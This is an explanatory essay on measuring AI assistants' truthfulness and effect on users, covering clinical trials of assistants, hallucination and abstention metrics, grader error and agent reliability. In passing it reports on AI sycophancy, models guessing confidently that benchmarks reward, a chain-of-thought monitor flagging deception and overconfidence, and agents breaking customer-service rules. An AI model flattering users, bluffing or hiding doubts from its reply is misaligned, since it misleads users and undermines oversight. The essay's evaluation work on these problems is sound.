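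The health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who reviewed the notes for 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and this rate fell by about 16 percentage points after revision. But the clinic physicians, who had met the patients, saw almost no improvement in the same 59 cases. Across all the plans they rated, they found errors in 64% of the originals, and the model's comments lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

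The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After the model's comments, health workers added 27 anaemia tests, and only one came back positive, a lower rate than the researchers got by testing everyone with relevant symptoms. Workers also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The model's comment was sound, and a grader who read only the comment would have passed it.

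Many people hope that professionals will filter out an assistant's bad advice, and health workers in one study did so only slightly. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the assistant's recommendations by whether following them would bring the worker's plan closer to the clinic physician's. Workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have, which made up just over half of the total, and 30% of the others.

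It is unclear which reviewers were right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model suggested more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risks. The clinic physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep up a demanding treatment. Either way, a study that relied on the health workers' approval, or on the academic reviews alone, would have reported a clear success.

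The study also lacked a randomised comparison of workers with and without the model. Each plan served as its own control, which removes differences between patients, but a worker might improve a plan just by looking at it again. This effect would have made the model look more helpful than it was, so it cannot explain the lack of improvement.

### Randomising people to an assistant

If a trial that randomly assigns people to have an assistant or not is meant to inform a practical decision, the control group should get whatever people would otherwise use. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with a search engine, and the chatbots did not look useful. They might have looked useful if the control group had answered without any help.

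*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model for its doctors needs the comparison between physicians with and without it. The model's score when working alone shows that the physicians using it did not get the full benefit of its abilities.

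The tools people use without the assistant are changing, and many members of a control group would now consult a chatbot anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such unsanctioned use among the threats to a trial. Banning it makes the difference between the groups clearer but the comparison less realistic. A pragmatic trial would allow it and record how much occurred. It would then measure the effect of providing this assistant to people who already have access to others, which an employer or health service can decide to do.

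The guidelines recommend pinning the model, so that everyone in the trial uses one fixed version. Otherwise an update halfway through changes the treatment, and it is unclear which version the result describes. But a pinned version may be obsolete by the time the result comes out, and users of a consumer app do not get one. Researchers can instead let the app update as usual, record the dates, and recruit both groups over the same period so that other changes over time affect them equally. This design measures the effect of the product as the company maintained it during those months, so it suits someone deciding whether to subscribe. A hospital that will install one release and keep it would learn more from a trial of a pinned version.

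Trial designers also have to choose whom to randomise. If a clinician has the assistant for one patient and not for the next, advice about the first may influence the care of the second. Trials in clinics therefore often randomise clinicians and count all of a clinician's patients in the same group. These trials need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so add less information than unrelated patients would.

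### Access and use

A trial can give people access to an assistant but cannot easily make them use it. An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of access, which is therefore usually smaller than the effect of use. Armitage's calculation for patients who stop taking a drug applies here with little change.

Suppose a health insurer gives a random half of its members access to an assistant and later asks everyone whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. In the control group 60% answer correctly, and in the group with access 62% do. The effect of access is 2 points. Only 25% of the members with access used the assistant, and nobody in the control group did. If access made no difference to the members who never used it, the whole improvement must come from the quarter who did:

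effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using it with access − share using it without)

2 points ÷ (25% − 0%) = 8 points

Comparing users with non-users directly could make a helpful assistant look harmful. Suppose the members who ignored the offer already knew more about medicines, and 64% of them answered correctly. For the whole group to average 62%, the quarter who used the assistant must have scored 56%, which is 8 points lower than the non-users. But the control group also contains a quarter who would have used the assistant if they had been offered it. The other three quarters scored 64% there as well, so this quarter must have scored 48% for the control group to average 60%. The assistant therefore raised the score of people like them from 48% to 56%.

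The calculation assumes that access affects people only through use. If the insurer's email announcing the assistant included a warning about painkillers, non-users would learn from it too, and dividing by 25% would exaggerate the effect of use. The calculation also assumes that users don't pass on what they learn to others in the trial. Finally, the insurer has to know what share of the control group used the assistant anyway. If 5% did, the divisor would be 20% and the effect of use would be 10 points.

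Low uptake also makes the estimate less precise. A margin of error of 1.5 points on the effect of access becomes 6 points on the effect of use. The insurer would need about 16 times as many members to detect the effect as reliably as in a trial where everyone used the assistant, because the effect of access is a quarter of the size and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size. The 8-point effect applies only to members who chose to use the assistant. Those who ignored it might have gained more or less.

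An insurer deciding whether to pay for the assistant should use the 2-point figure, because it can expect similar uptake among its members. The 8-point figure is more useful to a member who already intends to use the assistant.

Supervision can raise uptake. If a nurse sat with every member and made sure they asked the assistant the question, nearly everyone would use it, and the effect of access would be close to the effect of use. An insurer that only emailed its members could not expect the same result. The nurse might also help members word the question or understand the reply, and the trial would then measure the combined effect of the nurse and the assistant.

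Under the assumptions above, low uptake makes an effect smaller but does not reverse it. Suppose only 58% of members with access had answered correctly, compared with 60% of the control group. Unless the difference was due to chance, either using the assistant left members worse informed or access affected them in some other way.

### Trials in routine care

There is still little evidence from ordinary clinics. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed evaluations published between 2011 and 2025 and described the effects of such tools on clinical decisions and patients as uncertain. Two large randomised trials from 2026 show what a pragmatic design can measure and how little its outcomes can have to do with truthfulness.

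Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. They randomly assigned patients at two Chinese hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist, and analysed data from 2,069 of them. Consultations were 28.7% shorter on average for patients who used the chatbot alone than for those who went straight to the specialist (3.14 minutes against 4.41). Patients who used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Few trials of assistants test a design choice like staff help. In this one it made no detectable difference, so a hospital could run the chatbot without hiring anyone to assist.

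The main outcomes were time and ratings, so the trial could have succeeded even if some of the reports were wrong. Specialists also rated the chatbot's reports as much more helpful for coordinating care than the control group's, but the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The researchers came closest to checking accuracy when they compared the chatbot's reports with the specialists' own notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes were blank, so outright disagreement was rare. But the specialists had read the reports before writing their notes, so the notes were not an independent check.

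Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, came closer to measuring the result that matters to patients. Their trial was in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training see most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an assistant built into the clinics' record system and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The assistant, which used a fixed release of GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer typed them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Officers could ignore the advice, and the researchers did nothing to encourage use of the assistant. They describe the result as effectiveness in routine care rather than efficacy under enforced use.

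The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the trial randomised officers, which left the two groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 assistant patients, while another had 24 control patients and 329 assistant patients. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is quite possible but a large one is unlikely.

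Expert reviewers who read the notes from a sample of 2,000 visits found that officers with the assistant were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. As in Nigeria, improvement was clearer in the notes than in patients' outcomes.

Clinicians in the trial often did not fully follow good advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the assistant's most serious warnings, and judged 92% of them to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. A benchmark built from the same cases could have scored the assistant at 92%, which would have been a poor guide to its effect on care.

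Dividing the effect on patients by the 19.5% would not give a valid estimate of what full compliance would achieve, because officers who rejected an alert had still read it. The alert may have prompted them to ask another question or check a dose, so it could affect patients without being followed. Use was easy to define for the insurer's members, who either opened the assistant or did not. It is harder to define when an assistant appears on the screen automatically, so the effect of access is the safer figure to report.

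The trial's size limited what it could detect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that the assistant would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that officers could ignore. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they were too rare to compare, with 14 patients affected in the assistant group and 17 in the control group. Simulations based on the early results suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

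## What counts as a truthful answer

Serious harm is often too rare for a trial to measure, as it was in Kenya. Evaluators therefore usually measure something that happens earlier, mostly in the assistant's reply. There are several such measures, and the choice between them can change which assistant looks more truthful.

### From the reply to the user

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give to end a tenancy, and the correct answer is two months. The assistant's reply makes eight factual claims. Seven are true, but the other gives the notice period as one month. The table lists six outcomes a tester could record, starting with the one furthest from the tenant.

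| Outcome | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| Matched short answer | Wrong, because the reference answer is two months |
| Share of false claims | One in eight, or 12.5% |
| Reply with a major error | Yes, because the tenant asked about the notice period |
| Admitted uncertainty | None, unless the reply warned that the period depends on the type of tenancy |
| What the user then believes | One month, unless the tenant already knew better |
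| What the user does | Moves out a month early, or checks with an advice service and stays |

Testers can score the first four outcomes from the text alone, but they need to observe the tenant to score the last two. Whether the first four are surrogates depends on what the tester wants to know. The share of false claims directly measures how often an assistant's statements are wrong. For an employer who wants to know how often staff will be misled, the same figure is a surrogate, because a false claim misleads only someone who reads and accepts it. A false belief is also a surrogate for the harm it causes, since the tenant may never act on it. But actions are a poor measure of the assistant, because a tenant who checks everything can avoid harm even when the assistant is very unreliable.

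Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term *proxy displacement* for treating a convenient measure as if it were the important one, without evidence that the two are related. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases and raised false alarms for 18% of patients. They want evaluators to measure how using an AI system changes what people can do, including later without its help. For example, a tester could ask the tenant a week later what the notice period is.

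### What would validate a surrogate

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose an assistant makes a false statement in 10% of its replies, but hedges so much that users believe only 40% of these statements. Users then form a false belief after 4% of replies. A new version makes a false statement in 6% of replies, but sounds so confident that users believe 80% of these statements. The error rate has fallen by two-fifths, but users now form a false belief after 4.8% of replies.

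To distinguish the two versions, an evaluator would have to randomly assign users to several assistants and check that the assistants that make fewer false claims also leave fewer users with false beliefs. Showing that people who receive false replies hold more false beliefs would not be enough, because that is true of both versions. Bean and colleagues came close to such a check when they compared models' exam scores with how well people did when using the models, and found almost no relationship.

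OpenAI has published a more limited check on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so the fixed test predicted the size of the change quite well. This single comparison supports the choice of test messages, but it doesn't show that users were better informed, because both measurements concern only the replies.

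Some validation only compares tests with other tests. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, a test of health replies for clinicians, partly because gains on it have predicted gains on the company's internal tests. That is a reason to prefer it to older versions of HealthBench, but it is not evidence about patients.

### Guessing on SimpleQA

Scoring even one-word answers requires deciding how to count questions a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two small models on SimpleQA. GPT-5 thinking mini abstained on 52% of the questions, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. O4-mini's accuracy was two points higher, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

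If the two models know about the same amount, o4-mini gained very little by guessing. It attempted 51 more questions in every hundred and got two more right, a success rate of about 4%. OpenAI's explanation is that scoring by accuracy alone rewards even guesses this poor. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" never earns a point.

Artificial Analysis measures this habit with its hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it did not answer correctly. The rate is 26 ÷ 78, or 33%, for GPT-5 thinking mini and 75 ÷ 76, or 99%, for o4-mini. The table gives OpenAI's SimpleQA results for seven models without web access. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

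| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guessed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The two models that guessed least also had the least knowledge. OpenAI argues that recognising the limits of its knowledge can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate its confidence. But o4-mini is also small, and it guessed nearly every time, so small size alone does not prevent guessing.

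People use "hallucination rate" for several of these figures. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses it for wrong answers as a share of all SimpleQA questions, which gives 26% for GPT-5 thinking mini. For the same replies, Artificial Analysis' definition gives 33%, and counting wrong answers as a share of attempted answers gives 54%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, as some school exams do with negative marking. It argues that adding a few special tests would do little, because developers would still compete on the hundreds of existing tests that score only accuracy.

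The simplest version subtracts *k* points for each wrong answer:

score = correct − *k* × wrong

If a wrong answer loses *k* times as many points as a right answer earns, a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain by answering only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when *k* = 1, 75% when *k* = 3, and 90% when *k* = 9.

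On the SimpleQA results, any penalty above 0.04 points puts GPT-5 thinking mini ahead of o4-mini. With *k* = 1, GPT-5 thinking ranks first of the seven models with 15 points. GPT-5 thinking mini rises from sixth to fourth with −4, ahead of GPT-4o (−8), which gave twice as many correct answers. Five of the seven models score below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them. With *k* = 3, GPT-5 thinking mini ranks first with −56 and GPT-5 thinking second with −65, so the same program would beat all seven.

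These rankings depend on how models behave when they aren't told about a penalty. Models might abstain much more often if they were told that a wrong answer loses three points. Testers should therefore state the penalty in the prompt if they want to know whether a model *can* judge its own confidence, but leave it out if they are interested in ordinary use, because few users tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be for them.

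No single value of *k* is right for every user, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. If testers publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, readers can apply their own penalty. For some professional work, the penalty should be severe. In a test of legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

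### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of *k* = 1, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the test. Leading models' hallucination rates differed widely in late 2026. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The model's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have guessed on nearly 70% of the questions it did not get right.

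Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate does not make it the best choice for everyone. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. Given its hallucination rate, its accuracy must have been at most about 48%, compared with roughly 59% for Carbon. Argon would be a better choice than Carbon only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Carbon comes out ahead of Fable 5.1 once a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

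GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September, but Artificial Analysis revised the test in between. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy without changing its hallucination rate, so the loss of easy questions alone would not explain the rise. However, the revision also halved the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, so the two rates may reflect different sets of difficult questions.

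The rate can also rise when a model gives more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on four. Its hallucination rate is 90%, because it gave wrong answers to 36 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to the four it skipped, the rate rises to 36 out of 36, or 100%, although the model makes no new false statements.

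This could even lower the model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a 10% weight in the company's main index and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. Learning the four answers would reduce the model's combined points from these two measures from 6.5 to 6.4. The net score would instead rise from 24 to 28.

### False claims in ChatGPT conversations

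Real replies usually contain more than one claim, so testers have to decide whether to count claims or replies. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for both methods, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A language model with web access listed the factual claims in each reply and looked for minor and major errors. The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart.

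| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps identify models that make fewer mistakes by saying less. GPT-5 main made about one fewer correct claim per reply than GPT-4o, so it avoided some errors by making fewer claims. But a smaller share of its claims were false, so brevity cannot explain the whole improvement.

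Longer replies are more likely to contain an error. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, about 10% of replies with five claims contain an error, compared with 33% of replies with 20 claims. A long-winded assistant therefore does badly when testers measure the share of replies that contain an error, but it can do well when they measure the share of claims that are false, because adding obvious truths to a reply lowers the proportion that are false.

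Tests that award points for useful content also favour long replies. HealthBench grades replies against lists of criteria written by physicians, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on the main test by 58.4 to 56.9. With it, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5, because its replies were about a quarter shorter on average.

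### Different figures for the same model

The August 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced these models. They are also hard to compare with later ones. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 includes new charts of the same kind. Aigazine gives these values from them:

| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
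| GPT-5.1 thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 thinking's share of false claims apparently fell from 4.5% to 1.1% in four months, while its share of replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models for these comparisons and warns that the values may differ slightly from those at launch. These differences are larger than that, and a better version of the model should lower both figures.

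A rough calculation suggests that the measurement changed between August and December. In August, 100 GPT-5 thinking replies contained about 750 claims, of which about 34 were false, and about five replies had a major error. Most of the false claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few replies. At December's rate of 1.1%, 750 claims would include only about eight false ones, but about seven in 100 replies had a major error. Nearly every false claim would have to be a major error in a separate reply, unless the grader found many more claims in each reply than before. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or its method of dividing replies into claims.

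The difference matters to anyone who compares models across cards. False claims appear to fall by 82% between August's figure for GPT-5 thinking and December's for GPT-5.2 thinking, but they fall by 27% when both figures are December's. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 thinking as on a par with its predecessors or slightly better.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead used its test built from user-reported errors. The test measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at very low reasoning settings. The cases come from real users, who can report only the errors they notice. The test therefore probably contains too few of the errors that users accepted without suspicion, which matter most for false belief.

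### Admitting uncertainty

In a longer reply, a model can answer and indicate which parts are doubtful. A tester must then judge whether the stated confidence was appropriate, which is harder than counting abstentions.

Some tests, such as AbstentionBench, simplify the task by using questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing essential information. GPT-5 thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. A model that declined every question would score 100% on this measure, so testers also need to check how often a model declines questions it could have answered.

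OpenAI has also compared GPT-5.2 thinking's replies with its *chain of thought*, the working text a reasoning model produces before it answers. A monitor looked for several kinds of deception, including invented facts and final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. In traffic from pre-release tests, it flagged 1.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 thinking and 7.7% for GPT-5.1 thinking. This method can detect doubts that the model left out of its reply, but not overconfidence that is also present in its reasoning.

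### Correcting for grader error

Most of these figures rely on a language model as the grader, which also makes mistakes. For the August 2025 chart, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had listed, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify real errors the people had missed.

The 75% agreement between the grader and the people is hard to interpret. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as false, and the people apparently marked fewer. At those rates, they could disagree on a quarter of the claims only if they almost never marked the same ones, so the check probably used a sample with unusually many doubtful claims. Agreement on such a sample does not show how often the grader is wrong on ordinary claims.

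To correct an error rate, a tester needs to know the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of replies with an error that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of replies without an error that it passes. The corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 6% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate is

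(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9%

Out of 1,000 replies, 39 contain an error, and the grader flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 replies without an error, for 60 flags in total. Nearly half of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though it passes 97% of the error-free replies.

When errors are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. In this example, a sensitivity of 70% would give a true error rate of 4.5%, and 90% would give 3.4%. A specificity of 95% would give 1.3%, and 99% would give 6.3%. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 replies that are known to be free of errors. Even with that precision, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 5.1%.

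A low published rate can limit how many false alarms the grader could have raised. A grader with 97% specificity would flag about 3% of claims even if all of them were true. If OpenAI's grader flagged 0.8% of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims, it can have wrongly flagged no more than about 0.8% of the true ones. The figure does not show how many false claims the grader missed.

Grader error matters less for choosing between two models if the grader is equally accurate on both. With the sensitivity and specificity above, flagged rates of 6% and 5% correspond to true rates of 3.9% and 2.6%. The order stays the same, but the gap widens from 1 to 1.3 percentage points. The order can change if one model's style causes more false alarms. Suppose the grader's specificity is 97% for the model with the 5% flagged rate, but only 95% for the other model, which cites obscure sources that the grader cannot find.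 The model with the 6% flagged rate then has a true error rate of 1.3%, half that of the other. Testers therefore need to check a sample of each model's replies, including replies that the grader passed.

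## Repeated runs, averages and missing answers

Once the replies are graded, the tester has to turn the marks into a score. An explanatory analysis shows what a model can do when everything works, so it may drop failed runs, remove disputed questions or keep the best of several attempts. A pragmatic analysis counts every attempt, including refusals, timeouts and replies that stop halfway, because users get those too.

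### Failed and missing answers

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 100 are hard. Both get 95% of the other 900 right. On the hard questions, model A always times out, while model B gets half right and half wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of finished replies | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| False, as a share of all questions | 4.5% | 9.5% |

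Dropping the timeouts puts A ahead on accuracy because it removes the hard questions from A's test but not from B's. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they compare only the patients who took their assigned drug. An intention-to-treat analysis would count all 1,000 questions for both models, which puts B ahead. But B also makes more than twice as many false statements. A timeout wastes the user's time without misinforming anyone, so timeouts need their own figure, as abstentions do.

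A reply that the grader cannot check is like a patient who leaves a trial, since investigators often do not know what happened to that patient next. A request that times out is different, because the tester knows that the user got nothing. To account for unchecked replies, the tester can calculate the error rate twice, first assuming that they are all true and then that they are all false. If graders find 29 false replies in a sample of 10,000 but cannot check 200 others, the rate is between 0.29% and 2.29%. Checking more of those 200 would narrow the range far more than enlarging the sample.

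Some failures come from the testing equipment. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 100 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. A reply without usable code scored zero. But five requests to GPT-4.1, all for the same hard problem, got no response. The researchers dropped that problem for every model, because dropping it for GPT-4.1 alone would have given that model an easier test. This changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 percentage points. However, a test of how often a product fails its users should count a missing response as a failure, unless the product would have sent the request again.

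### Disputed questions and best attempts

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the other 26 tasks with results on the full set. Accuracy rose significantly on the smaller set, and so did most models' calibration scores, which measure how well stated confidence matches actual success. Calibration scores can rise when faulty tasks are removed because a model that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

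Removing a task with a wrong answer key corrects the measurement, but removing an ambiguous task makes the test more explanatory and less like real use, because real customers' requests are often ambiguous. Testers should decide which tasks to remove without looking at which models failed them, and publish the score with and without those tasks.

Taking the best of several attempts can also raise a score considerably. A model that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.5⁵), but only a 3% chance of five successes. The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not to someone asking about a tax deadline, who has no way to pick the right answer out of five. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that operate business software, Opus and Qwen had the same best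 score on a task, 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce it in other runs.

### Two ways to be wrong 10% of the time

Average accuracy does not show whether a model's errors are random or always fall on the same questions. Two models can both have 90% accuracy, but over five runs, one that errs at random will answer about 59% of questions correctly every time (0.9⁵), while one that always errs on the same 10% of questions will answer the other 90% correctly every time.

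The difference matters to a user who asks again to check. With random errors, two attempts are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. If the answers agree, the chance that they are wrong is at most 1.2% (1 ÷ 82), and if they disagree, the user knows to look further. With consistent errors, the second answer always matches the first and is still wrong 10% of the time. The match makes the user more confident but isn't evidence that the answer is right, so the user needs a different source. The calculation for random errors also assumes that the user asks again in a new conversation, because in the same one the model can read its first answer.

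Real models' errors are partly random and partly consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o completed customer-service tasks on 60% of attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. Purely random errors would have given 1.7%, and purely consistent errors 60%.

Mehta also ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 18.5% of single attempts. When three attempts agreed, which happened on 62% of questions, it was wrong 12.2% of the time. If its errors were random, that figure would have been at most 1.2%. Taking the majority answer of three attempts improved accuracy even less, by 0.1 to 2 points across the four models. For the three models where Mehta compared the two, disagreement between runs was better at identifying wrong answers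 than self-rated confidence, which was little or no better than chance.

Some of these consistent errors were grading mistakes. Mehta's automatic grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Of 52 consistent answers to hard questions that the grader marked wrong, about 30% were correct. A faulty answer key has the same effect, since a model that repeats the correct answer loses the point every time. Testers should therefore check the answer key before concluding that a model has a fixed false belief.

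The type of task also affects how much a second attempt helps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random part made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer, so asking again may reveal more errors in a long calculation than in a remembered fact. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced.

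Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that consistent errors spread misinformation, because everyone who asks gets the same false answer, while random errors cause confusion and let people pick the answer they prefer. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they found that changes to the prompt barely affected accuracy but changed the answer to more than half of the questions. The models were small and are now old, so the figure may not apply to current assistants, but it shows that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers.

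### Reliability of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of 15 *agents*, models that carry out a task in several steps using tools, on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing or reading files. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. From the results they calculated twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability and safety.

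For each task, they calculate *outcome consistency* from the share of successful attempts, *p*:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures only whether the result repeats. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) had the same consistency, 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. A user therefore needs to see both accuracy and consistency.

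The formula corrects a mistake in the preprint's version. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the earlier version gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The new formula scores agents somewhat too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five attempts cannot split evenly, so it always scores at least 0.04 and averages 0.2.

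The next table gives results for two OpenAI models, from the GAIA page and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column shows how well a model's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Separation by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
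| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 points while consistency barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues report a similar pattern across models released over 24 months, with large gains in accuracy and small ones in reliability. With only 26 tasks, a difference of 0.03 in consistency could easily be due to chance. Users can still be better off when consistency is flat, because a more accurate model fails less often.

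The study probably overestimates how consistent models are in ordinary use, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could, and many products set it higher. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are out of date, but the methods would work equally well on current models.

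### The size of an error

Rabanser and colleagues weighted errors by the harm they do. They had a language model check each τ-bench conversation for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rate the severity of each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, so its expected harm was 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.04.

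The overall reliability score excludes this figure so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. But the figure is itself an average, so a 1% chance of a high-severity violation gives the same result as a 4% chance of a low-severity one. Few companies would consider four minor mistakes as bad as one lost database. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting how often violations of each severity occur.

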